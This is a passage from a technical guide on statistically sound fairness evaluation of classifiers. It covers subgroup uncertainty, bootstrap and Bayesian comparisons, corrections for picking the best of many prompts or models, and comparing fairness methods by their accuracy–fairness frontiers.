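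The test is still steadier than a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times and retrained the model each time. For one small subgroup, a fixed threshold of 0.10 flagged a violation in about half the splits, while their test flagged none. In census data, the fixed threshold also missed a significant difference in a large subgroup because the difference was below the threshold.

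The follow-up, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, uses these intervals to calculate significant excess, and warns that a real disparity in a small subgroup can remain "uncertified". An evaluator should report such a subgroup as unresolved. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, the paper's audit of about 31 overlapping subgroups found an average of 0.3 significant differences in true-positive rates and a mean significant excess of 0.0007. On the larger COMPAS dataset, it found about 27 significant differences among 35 subgroups. The German Credit model may be fairer, or its test set may be too small to reveal similar disparities.

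The same paper proposes a training method that mostly ignores disparities that noise could explain. On German Credit, this avoided reducing predictive performance to remove differences that might not exist. But the method can leave a real disparity in a small subgroup uncorrected.

### A nonsignificant gap does not prove equality

Suppose an evaluator tests C on 100 younger and 100 older people, and the true accuracy gap between the groups is 0.06. A test of this size has only about 22% power to detect the gap, so nearly four in five such tests would find no significant difference. An evaluator who reported a nonsignificant result as evidence of equal accuracy would usually hide the gap.

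*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this mistake in an algorithm that returns "Model fairness certified" whenever it finds no significant disparity. Under that rule, an unfair model is more likely to be certified if its developer tests it on fewer people.

To show that two subgroups have nearly equal scores, an evaluator should first choose a tolerance Δ, the largest gap that would be acceptable. The claim is justified if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −Δ and Δ. If both subgroups have the same true accuracy p, the number of people needed in each for this to happen in 80% of tests is

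n ≈ 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

The constant is larger here because the whole interval has to lie between the two limits. B has an accuracy of 0.83 for both age groups, so showing that its age gap is below 0.05 takes about 1,190 people in each group.

Under this rule, a developer with a fair classifier benefits from collecting more data, because a small test set leaves the interval too wide to pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) designs fairness measures around hypothesis tests and reports that they also encourage data collection. Even so, results for extremely small subgroups remain uncertain.

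### Testing more people from small subgroups

The most direct remedy is to include more members of small subgroups than a random sample would. Suppose older people make up 5% of the population that will use C. A random test set of 2,000 people then has about 100 older people, and the minimum detectable age gap is about 0.11. If the evaluator instead tests 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people, the minimum falls to about 0.045 with the same total number of people.

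To get overall accuracy, the evaluator must then weight each subgroup's accuracy by its share of the population. For C this gives 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.877. The plain average over the 2,000 people would be 0.85, which is too low because half of them are older. Oversampling also raises the standard error of overall accuracy slightly, from 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, because fewer younger people take part. The standard error for older people falls from 3.8 to 1.2.

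This works only if the evaluator knows the population shares and the extra people are typical of their subgroup. If the extra older patients all come from one hospital, the evaluator can't separate the effect of age from that of the hospital. Copying existing records doesn't help, because the copies contain no new information.

For a rare disease, the evaluator can also recruit extra people who have it. This does not by itself distort the true-positive rate, which uses only people with the disease, but overall accuracy then needs weights for both subgroup and true label. Patients from a specialist clinic may have more advanced disease that is easier to detect, which would inflate the true-positive rate.

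Better records sometimes enlarge a small subgroup without extra testing. Feeney and colleagues reprocessed the health records behind their heart scans and found that most patients listed as "other" were Asian or had no recorded race.

If there are plenty of people to sample but true labels are expensive, unlabelled examples can help. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that estimates the missing labels and combines them with the known ones. If those estimates are systematically wrong for a small subgroup, that subgroup's score will be wrong too.

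### Borrowing information from other cells

When no more people are available, a statistical model can use results from similar cells. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating each cell's score as the sum of several effects. For Hispanic women over 80, the estimate includes an effect for Hispanic patients, one for women, one for people over 80 and one for the cell itself. It can also include other facts about the patients, such as their average number of earlier hospital visits.

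The method chooses the effects that minimise

Σ (estimated score − measured score)² / σ_k² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects),

where the first sum runs over all cells and σ_k² is the sampling variance in cell k. Larger cells have smaller variances, so they count for more. If λ is zero, each estimate equals the measured score. If λ is very large, every cell gets the same average. The evaluator chooses a value in between by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest.

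Herlihy and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population and drew test sets of 5,000 from it, so they knew the true scores. Dividing patients by race, age and sex gave 32 cells. Eight of these had fewer than 10 patients in the test set, and there were six Hispanic women over 80. Across 20 test sets, the regression estimates were much closer to the truth than the measured scores, especially in cells with 25 patients or fewer.

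The gain in certainty was more modest. The 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true score about as often as they should. Standard intervals would need about 56% more people to become 20% narrower, so a cell with six patients would need nine or ten.

The regression assumes that cells with an attribute in common tend to have similar scores, but this assumption fails for A. Its accuracy is 0.76 for both older women and younger men, which splitting by sex or age alone does not reveal. In a small test, the penalty on the separate cell effects would pull both estimates up towards A's overall accuracy of 0.84, hiding the kind of disparity that crossing the attributes should reveal. This problem fades with more data, because the penalty then shrinks the cell effects less.

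Bayesian shrinkage is simpler because it pulls each cell's score towards the overall average without considering which attributes the cells share. One common version is

estimate = m̄ + [τ² / (τ² + σ_k²)] × (Y_k − m̄),

where Y_k is the measured score in cell k, m̄ is the average across cells and τ² is the true variance between cells. The fraction in square brackets is close to 1 for large cells, which keep nearly all of their measured difference from the average, and close to 0 for very small ones. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate τ² from the same data, and a few cells give a poor estimate of it.

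Shrinkage usually reduces the total error across all cells, but it can make the estimate too high for a cell whose true score is low. With 25 people per cell and the correct τ², the fraction for A's older women is about 0.47. Their estimate would average 0.84 − 0.47 × 0.08 = 0.80, although their true accuracy is 0.76. Measured gaps tend to be too large, but the spread between shrunken scores tends to be too small, so an evaluator should not calculate a gap from shrunken scores as if they were ordinary scores.

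In the diabetes experiment, this version of shrinkage was about as accurate as the regression, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to calculate intervals for the shrinkage estimates. They also tested an earlier Bayesian regression, called model-based metrics, which produced the narrowest intervals. Those intervals contained the true score much less often than they should have, so they understated the uncertainty about small subgroups.

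### Intervals that hold for all subgroups at once

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score. If an evaluator calculates separate intervals for 40 subgroups and their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one interval misses its true score. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of subgroups. With 40 subgroups, this makes each interval about 1.65 times as wide, and detecting a given difference requires about twice as many people.

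In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use a bootstrap that accounts for overlap between subgroups, such as women and older women. For each resample of the test set, they recalculate every subgroup's disparity and record the largest deviation from the original values across all subgroups. The 95th percentile of these deviations determines the bounds for every subgroup.

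Cherian and Candès first scale each deviation according to the subgroup's share of the data, because otherwise the smallest subgroups would produce almost all the largest deviations and make every bound uselessly wide. They stop adjusting the scale for subgroups below a chosen share, such as 1%, because the sampling errors of such small subgroups are too hard to estimate. Bounds for those subgroups can therefore remain very wide.

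Auditors can use these bounds to certify a model by showing that no subgroup's disparity exceeds a stated limit. Unlike the certificate that Tang and colleagues issue, this one is harder to obtain with less data. To flag subgroups for concern, Cherian and Candès offer a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. They used it to check 58 overlapping subgroups in the COMPAS data for false-positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average, with that expected share limited to 10%.

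Tang and colleagues calculate their intervals without resampling. Their method gives every test example the same weight, then finds the smallest change in the weights that would produce a proposed set of disparities. If the change is too large, the method rejects that set. The sets it does not reject form a confidence region covering all the subgroups.

In simulations with two to ten groups, the 95% regions contained the true disparities 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. But Tang and colleagues compared their method with Cherian and Candès's first bootstrap, not the rescaled version, which is meant to give usable bounds for smaller groups. The smallest groups in the simulations also had about 200 examples each, so the results provide little evidence about groups of 10 or 20. An evaluator can use the regions without adopting the rule that treats a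 nonsignificant result as proof of fairness.

### Evidence from outside the test scores

For a subgroup of six people, an evaluator may learn more by studying how the model works than by calculating another interval. Specialists can review each error, check whether the subgroup's images or recordings are of lower quality, and find out how many people from the subgroup were in the training data. An evaluator can also change inputs and see how the predictions change, which doesn't require many people from the subgroup.

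Roy and colleagues tested a version of this last approach. They replaced facts related to group membership with values typical of a reference group and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They also measured how far the predictions were from the recorded labels. They wanted to tell whether a disparity came from the model's use of those facts or from errors in the labels. The procedure classified all 144 cases correctly when they changed the right facts and at most one of these causes was present.

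They then gave the procedure unrelated facts in 48 cases where the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. It gave no warning of an error in any of them. An evaluator who uses such a check should choose the facts in advance, explain why they are relevant and publish the list. A positive result can suggest where to look for a cause, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong for the subgroup.

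## Testing whether one classifier beats another, and correcting for picking the best of many

After testing, the evaluator has a fixed set of trained classifiers and their predictions for the same people. The remaining uncertainty comes from who happened to be in the test set. A paired bootstrap estimates that uncertainty for accuracy and fairness together.

### The paired bootstrap

The evaluator needs a table with one row per test person, giving the person's subgroup, true label and the prediction of every classifier. The procedure has five steps:

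1. From each cell, draw rows at random with replacement until the new cell is as large as the original. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score every classifier on these same rows.
3. Recompute overall accuracy, all the subgroup scores and the unfairness measure. Find the worst subgroup afresh, because it may have changed.
4. Work out which classifiers dominate which, and which are on the frontier.
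5. Repeat the first four steps several thousand times and keep the results.

Drawing within cells keeps even small cells in every resample. For true-positive rates, the evaluator should draw separately from the positives and negatives in each cell. If a hospital has several records per patient, the evaluator should draw patients rather than records.

The middle 95% of the resampled differences between two classifiers gives an interval for the true difference. Suppose B and C are tested on the same 1,000 people, 250 from each cell, and score 0.83 and 0.85. If one is right and the other wrong for 10% of people, the interval for C's lead runs from just above zero to 0.04. Drawing different people for each classifier would widen the interval to about −0.01 to 0.05, because one classifier might get an easier sample than the other. The separate intervals for B and C overlap widely even though the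 interval from the shared sample excludes zero, so overlapping intervals do not show that two classifiers are tied.

The bootstrap works poorly in tiny cells. If a classifier is right about all 10 people in a cell, it scores 1.00 in every resample, so the interval has no width. More generally, small samples allow few different resamples. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn note in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) that two observations allow only three different resamples, and three observations allow ten.

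### How often one classifier dominates another

In each resample, the first classifier dominates the second, the second dominates the first, or neither does, so the shares of resamples with each outcome add up to 1. Budszuhn and colleagues use such shares to decide which candidates in a noisy search to evaluate again. They assume independent evaluations, so they compare every resample of one candidate with every resample of the other. But classifiers tested on the same people should be compared only within the same resample.

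The evaluator can also count how often each classifier is on the frontier across resamples. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does the same for rankings by a single score. One of its examples compares 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, but they came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, while the third-place system came first in 26.4%. The test could not separate the top three, although the leaderboard placed the third system below the other two.

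### Why these shares are not probabilities

When one of the two scores is worst-group accuracy, a dominance share of 70% can be far from the probability that one classifier is truly better on both, because resampling adds to the downward bias of the lowest group score.

Suppose an evaluator tests B and C on 100 people per cell and, by luck, measures every cell exactly right. Both are then correctly placed on the measured frontier. But each resample is like another test of that size, and across resamples C looks fairer more often than B does. If B and C make their mistakes independently, C also has the higher overall accuracy in about 77% of resamples. C therefore dominates B in a little over half of the resamples, although it does not dominate B in truth or in the original test.

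The problem arises because the minimum has a kink where two subgroups tie, so a tiny change in the scores can change which subgroup is worst. Fang and Santos (2014) prove in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that the standard bootstrap is inconsistent for functions with such kinks, so more data need not make its answers right. Drawing fewer examples than the original test set contains can work, because the sampling noise is then much larger than the accidental score differences between truly equal subgroups, which leaves them nearly tied relative to the noise.

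Xu and colleagues take this approach, drawing 268 of the 500 programming tasks each time. But no general rule gives the best number to draw, and a smaller resample can hide a small real difference. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, lists the main drawbacks of the available remedies as sensitivity to such settings and heavy computation.

Dominance and frontier shares are still useful for measuring stability. If C dominates A in 99% of resamples, the result hardly depends on which people the evaluator sampled for the test set. A share near 50% means the test is inconclusive, and it does not show which classifier is more likely to be better.

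### A Bayesian comparison

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, replace resampling with a probability model of each subgroup's confusion matrix, which counts true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Before seeing the data, they treat every combination of the four underlying probabilities as equally likely. After seeing the counts, the probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1:

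(π_TP, π_TN, π_FP, π_FN) ~ Dirichlet(1 + TP, 1 + TN, 1 + FP, 1 + FN).

The evaluator draws a set of probabilities for each subgroup and calculates both accuracy and the fairness gap from them. Thousands of draws show how the two scores vary together. Because one is added to each count, a cell with 10 correct predictions out of 10 still has some uncertainty, whereas the bootstrap would give it none.

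Barrainkua and colleagues then compare two classifiers using a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. In their tests, two classifiers are equivalent if their accuracies and their gaps both differ by no more than 0.01. One outperforms the other if it is better on both scores and the differences fall outside this region.

One of their examples uses the Adult census data and defines the gap as the difference in true-positive rates between men and women. An ordinary support vector machine classifier had an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.07. A version trained with a fairness constraint had an accuracy of 0.83 and a gap of 0.09. The ordinary classifier scored better on both measures, but the probability that it outperformed the other was only 0.41. The probability that the two were equivalent was 0.2, as was the probability that the ordinary classifier was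 more accurate but less fair.

One classifier may be better on both accuracy and fairness even when neither dominates on the measured scores. In another comparison on the same data, a linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.805 and a gap of 0.05, while its fairness-constrained version had an accuracy of 0.801 and a gap of 0.01. The probability that the constrained version was better on both was 0.21.

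These probabilities are probably too cautious, for two reasons. First, after drawing the underlying probabilities, Barrainkua and colleagues draw a new confusion matrix of the original size and calculate the scores from that. This adds a second round of sampling noise, so the results describe how the classifiers would score on another test of the same size, and their spread is about 1.4 times as wide as the uncertainty about the true scores. Second, they model each classifier separately, which ignores that both were tested on the same easy and hard cases.

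An evaluator can avoid both problems by skipping the second draw and counting paired outcomes. For each subgroup and true label, the evaluator counts the people for whom both classifiers are right, only the first is, only the second is, and neither is. The Dirichlet model works equally well with these four counts, but it does not remove the bias of the minimum.

### The gain that chance gives the best of many

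So far the evaluator has compared classifiers chosen in advance. But developers often try dozens of candidates and report the one with the largest measured gain over a reference classifier. The largest of many noisy gains is positive on average even if no candidate is better than the reference.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares picking the best of many models to a newsletter scam. The sender tells half the readers that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who got the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one of the 1,024 original readers has received ten correct predictions in a row and may well pay for the eleventh.

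White's test asks whether the best candidate's gain is larger than such a search would produce by luck. Let Δ_i be candidate i's measured gain over the reference and Δ_i* its gain in one resample. The difference Δ_i* − Δ_i is the part of the resampled gain that comes from resampling noise. In each resample, the evaluator records the largest of these differences across all N candidates. Their average is the chance baseline:

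B(N) = average over resamples of max_i (Δ_i* − Δ_i).

The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the noise ceiling. The p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the best measured gain.

All candidates must be scored on the same resamples, because their gains are correlated. Suppose 10 candidates are no better than the reference and each gain has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the gains were independent, the largest would average about 1.5 points. But all the gains are measured against the same reference, so they share its sampling error. If that shared error accounts for half the variance of each gain, the average falls to about 1.1 points. A correction based only on the number of candidates ignores this correlation, so it is too strict when many candidates are nearly identical.

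### Is the best prompt better than chance?

Marchenko and Somov apply White's test to worst-group gains over a simple starting prompt. Each candidate is a different prompt for the language model Gemma 3 12B, which reads a text and answers yes or no, so each prompt produces a different classifier. Most candidates come from prompt optimizers, programs that use another language model to write new prompts and keep those that score well on separate data. Eleven others change only the starting prompt's rule for unsure cases, which makes the model more or less strict.

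They used three test sets. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic and groups comments by the identity they mention, with eight groups. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another and has ten genres of text. The third asks about toxicity in six languages. The score was the lowest balanced accuracy of any group, and each comparison used 4,000 paired resamples. Gains are in percentage points:

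| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Noise ceiling | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. Only the gain on MultiNLI exceeded the noise ceiling.

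Of the 36 CivilComments prompts, 31 significantly changed accuracy on the worse-served label (toxic or non-toxic) compared with the starting prompt; 14 raised it and 17 lowered it. The prompts mostly reduced missed toxic comments while adding false alarms, or did the reverse. None significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five lowered it, so looking only at the worst-group score would not have missed a general improvement.

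The chance baseline for worst-group balanced accuracy was about three times the baseline for balanced accuracy on the whole test set. One reason is that each group contains only part of the data. Another is that the worst group can change, as it often did on CivilComments. Noise then affected different prompts through different groups, so their gains were less correlated, which tends to make the largest gain bigger by chance.

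White's proof assumes that the measured gains follow a normal distribution in large samples. That holds for averages, but a difference between two minima can violate it when groups are nearly tied, so the CivilComments baseline is approximate. When Marchenko and Somov centred the gains differently for a related worst-group measure, the p-value changed only from 0.146 to 0.109. An error of that size would not make a gain with a p-value of 0.74 significant.

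### Raising the minimum or helping the group that started worst

In the multilingual test, the starting prompt did worst on Amharic. Two prompts from an optimizer called GEPA, produced with random seeds 42 and 43, improved Amharic considerably, but German then became the worst language. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Prompt | Amharic | German | Gain for Amharic | Gain in the minimum |
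|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 72.1 | 77.7 | | |
| GEPA, seed 42 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| GEPA, seed 43 | 78.2 | 74.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |

Amharic improved more with seed 43, but the lowest group score rose more with seed 42. The Amharic gain was statistically significant for both seeds, while the gain in the lowest score was not significant for either. The lowest score can't rise by more than the score of the group that started worst, because the new lowest score is at most that group's new score. The two gains are equal only if the same group stays worst.

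A stricter rule for unsure cases cannot explain the improvement from seed 43. The best of the eleven simple edits caught 76% of toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones. The seed 43 prompt caught 85% and wrongly flagged 29%.

The same reversal occurs in the running example. Suppose a company is considering replacing A, which scores 0.76 for both older women and younger men. B would raise the minimum by 0.07 and C by 0.06, so B is better by that measure. For younger men, however, C would raise the score more, by 0.12 compared with 0.07 for B.

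The gain in the minimum is the right measure when every group must meet a certain standard. The gain for the group that started worst is better for judging a remedy for a known harm, such as one that younger men have complained about with A. Other groups' scores then belong in the report too, since the remedy could help younger men by shifting the harm to another group.

The evaluator should name the worst-scoring group in advance or identify it on separate data. Otherwise, the group may have scored lowest partly by chance, and its score will tend to rise when the comparison changes, even without a real improvement. Marchenko and Somov named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data, and they estimate that choosing it on the test set would have inflated its gains by less than 5%. This risk is greater when several groups have scores near the lowest, as on CivilComments.

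### More groups, fewer findings

Dividing a fixed test set reduces statistical power, and the loss on MultiNLI was large. On the whole test set, 17 of the 22 optimizer prompts had significant gains in balanced accuracy. Marchenko and Somov then divided the same examples into random groups and compared the lowest group scores. With ten groups, typically none of the 22 gains was significant. The average size of the differences had not changed, but the intervals had widened roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of groups.

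Because the groups are random, the lost findings reflect what an evaluator can expect to lose just by looking at the worst of ten small groups, not a difference in fairness. With the ten real genres, two gains were significant. A nonsignificant worst-group gain may therefore reflect the number of groups more than the quality of the classifier.

Worst-group findings were also harder to repeat. Marchenko and Somov split each test set into two halves 100 times, looked for differences between prompts whose intervals excluded zero on one half, and checked whether the difference had the same sign on the other:

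| Score | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group balanced accuracy | 60% | 82% | 87% |
| Average balanced accuracy across groups | 89% | 97% | 95% |

Noise alone would give about 50%, so the CivilComments findings were only slightly more repeatable than chance. A smoothed minimum, which gives low-scoring groups more weight without relying on any single group, was almost as repeatable as the average. But on CivilComments it also ranked the prompts almost exactly as the average did, so it measured something close to average performance.

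### When the gain depends on the model

Four optimizer prompts significantly improved the group that had started worst. Marchenko and Somov gave the same prompts to two other language models, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the starting prompt and found largely the same groups difficult. The gains are again in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a significant result:

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
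|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, seed 43, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, seed 42, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, "verbatim" genre | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, "verbatim" genre | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

(APE is another optimizer.) None of the gains carried over, and three of the new results were significant losses. The original gains more likely came from the optimizers fitting the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes than from luck, because lucky gains should have been followed by results near zero.

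This does not refute the gains on Gemma, because a prompt and a model together make one classifier, and changing the model produces a different one. A company that will use the prompt only with Gemma can still rely on the original test, but that test does not support the claim that the prompt itself makes toxicity detection fairer. The evidence is narrow, however, because it covers only four gains and two further models.

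### Seven checks on a worst-group gain

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks. The first six need only the existing predictions:

1. Score the candidates without groups, to see whether they improve anything overall or only exchange one kind of error for another.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups of the same number, to see how much the division alone affects the result.
3. Compare the best gain with the chance baseline and noise ceiling, and state the number of candidates.
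4. Count how often the same group stays worst across resamples.
5. Repeat the comparison with a different number of groups, and give the width of the intervals.
6. Report the gain for the group that started worst next to the gain in the minimum.
7. Try the candidate with another model.

The seventh check is for claims about a prompt, and it has no direct equivalent for a finished classifier such as a bank's loan model. It cost less than $2.50 per test set. The other six checks apply to any set of classifiers.

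The third check needs a noise ceiling estimated from the actual candidates. Before running the optimizers on the multilingual data, Marchenko and Somov estimated a ceiling of 3.1 points from the simple edits. The ceiling for the optimizers' prompts was 4.4, because the answers from those prompts differed from the starting prompt's about twice as often as the answers from the edits did, and more differences make gains noisier. Of the 18 predictions the two had registered in advance, nine failed (including this one), five held, and four held in part.

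All three tests were yes-or-no tasks with equal numbers of each label in every group. Real test sets usually have small groups and rare positive labels, which would make the worst-group score even noisier. The multilingual pool also contained only nine optimizer prompts, so the chance baselines should not be applied to other data.

### Correcting for many comparisons

White's test concerns only the best candidate. An evaluator may also want to know which other candidates beat the reference, or in which subgroups two classifiers differ. Comparing A, B and C in pairs across the four cells gives 12 tests. The chance of at least one false finding grows with the number of tests, as it does with separate intervals for many subgroups.

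Holm's method limits that chance to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of findings that are false. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/12, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings.

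Suppose the four smallest of the 12 p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.10. Only the first is significant under Holm's method, because 0.008 is above 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. The first three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.012 is below 0.05 × 3/12 = 0.0125.

Holm's method suits a claim that one classifier is better, where a single false finding would mislead, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for subgroups that deserve a closer look. Cherian and Candès use Benjamini–Hochberg to flag subgroups in their audits, as do Tang and colleagues. Cherian and Candès prove that it works in large samples if the subgroups do not overlap or if each person's score is binary, such as right or wrong.

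If no subgroup has a real disparity, every flag is false, so the false share is 100% whenever the audit flags anything. The expected false share then equals the chance of flagging at least one subgroup, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore as strict as Holm's method about false alarms when no disparity is real, and it becomes more lenient as the number of real disparities grows.

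The result also depends on which comparisons the evaluator includes in the correction. Marchenko and Somov corrected the Amharic gains across the nine optimizer prompts, but the gains in the minimum across all 20 candidates. Judging from the published intervals, the 6.1-point gain would just remain significant after a correction across all 20, while the 5.5-point gain probably would not. The evaluator should choose the list of comparisons before seeing the scores. If a company only wants to know whether C should replace A for older women, it needs one test and no correction.

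### Estimating how good the winner is

A winner can pass every test and still have an inflated score, because picking the highest score favors models that got lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate this inflation by picking a new winner in each resample and comparing its resampled score with its original score. They average the excess and scale it down because the resamples are smaller than the full test set. Subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowered the score of the two leaders on the programming test from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

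To check the method, they ranked systems on half the tasks in each of 14 tests and measured the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method can overcorrect when the true differences between systems are about as large as the noise. It corrects a single average score, so an evaluator applying it to worst-group accuracy would also have to account for the bias from taking the minimum across groups.

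A simpler solution is to choose the winner on one half of the test set and score it on the other. Marchenko and Somov used this to check whether the optimizers had discarded better prompts than those they returned. When they picked and scored the best prompt on the same data, it seemed to beat the returned one by 2.1 points on average. When they picked it on one half and scored it on the other, it scored 0.1 points lower than the returned one.

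The result from a single split depends on who lands in which half, so the evaluator should repeat the split and average the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, develop a version of this method that also gives confidence intervals. They fix the shortlist of candidates first and use data that played no part in the search. In each split, they weight the candidates by their scores instead of choosing one, because a slight change in the data can change which one scores best. Their estimate therefore measures the performance of this weighted choice, which may differ from that of the single candidate a company deploys.

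Splitting the test set also halves every subgroup. This is acceptable when the test set includes 2,000 older women, but if it includes only 30, the evaluator would choose the winner using 15 of them and score it on the other 15.

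## Comparing training methods by their whole frontiers

Comparing two fairness methods is harder than comparing two trained classifiers, because a method yields a different classifier at each trade-off setting. A researcher therefore has to compare two curves, whose shapes depend partly on how many classifiers the researcher trained with each method and how they picked the best ones.

### Running an equal comparison

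The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets before training anything, and use the same split for every method.
2. Give every method the same tuning budget. Count everything that produces another candidate, including learning rates, random seeds and saved versions of a half-trained model.
3. Sweep the trade-off setting from no correction at all to the strongest available.
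4. Find each method's frontier on the validation set and freeze that list of classifiers.
5. Score the frozen classifiers once on the test set, and plot all of them.

Saved versions count because they can differ a good deal. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) compares two models that predict people's professions from their biographies. The models share every setting and the random seed, but one is from the fifth pass through the training data and the other from the ninth. For DJs, the later model performed fairly evenly between people from wealthy countries and others, but not between men and women. The earlier model was uneven on both attributes but had a higher overall true-positive rate.

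Methods given the same number of trials can use different amounts of computing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms on every dataset, with randomly drawn settings. One of the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on. Some fairness methods were also more accurate on test data than the ordinary models, and Cruz and Hardt suggest the extra computing as one reason. A comparison should therefore state both the number of trials and the computing time.

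Trade-off settings are not directly comparable across methods, because one method may use a penalty weight and another a tolerance for the fairness gap. Researchers should therefore compare classifiers by their measured accuracy and fairness gap. They should also score every method on the same subgroup split, since the choice of split can change which method looks better.

### Why the test set should not pick the frontier

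Suppose one method supplies 10 candidates and another supplies 100, and all 110 classifiers have a true accuracy of 0.84 and the same true gap. On a test set of 1,000 people, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 10 will look 1.8 points more accurate than it is, on average, and the best of the 100 will look 2.9 points more accurate. The second method therefore seems to lead by 1.1 points, or by about 0.8 if the candidates share half of their error variance. This apparent lead comes entirely from the chance baseline, which is higher for the second method because its N is larger.

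Noise can also create a curve where none exists. If the errors in accuracy and in the gap are unrelated, N identical candidates leave an average of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

classifiers on the measured frontier. That is about 2.9 for 10 candidates and 5.2 for 100. They look like a trade-off, although every classifier is the same. If the researcher pools all 110 candidates, each is equally likely to be on the joint frontier, so the method with 100 candidates will supply ten elevenths of it on average.

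Giving each method the same number of candidates removes most of this advantage, but a method whose candidates differ more from one another still benefits more from luck. Both frontiers will also be too optimistic. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) follows the common practice of building each frontier from the test scores of all the models evaluated in a run, so its frontiers probably overstate how well each weighting method would perform on new people.

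Choosing classifiers on the validation set also involves luck, but that luck does not carry over to the test set, so some of the frozen classifiers will be dominated there. The researcher should leave them on the chart, because deleting them would mean choosing on the test set.

### One number for a whole curve

Two curves are easy to compare when one is better everywhere. Han and colleagues point out that when the curves cross, each method is better only within some range. Researchers who still want to pick one method reduce each curve to a single number.

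The most common choice is hypervolume. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than the classifiers on both scores, and measures the area between it and the frontier. If a frontier's classifiers have accuracies a₁ < a₂ < … < a_k and gaps u₁ < u₂ < … < u_k, and the reference point has accuracy a₀ and gap u₀, then

hypervolume = Σ (a_i − a_(i−1)) × (u₀ − u_i).

A larger hypervolume is better. If one frontier dominates another, it has the larger hypervolume for any reference point that is worse in both accuracy and fairness than every point on both frontiers. If the frontiers cross, the choice of reference point can change which one has the larger hypervolume.

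In an invented example, method E yields two classifiers, one with an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.10, the other with an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap of 0.06. Method F also yields two, one with an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.08, the other with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.02. None of the four classifiers dominates another.

| Reference accuracy | Reference gap | Hypervolume, E | Hypervolume, F | Winner |
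|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | Tie |
| 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.0096 | 0.0084 | E |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0488 | 0.0588 | F |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.3368 | 0.3308 | E |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.3008 | 0.3108 | F |

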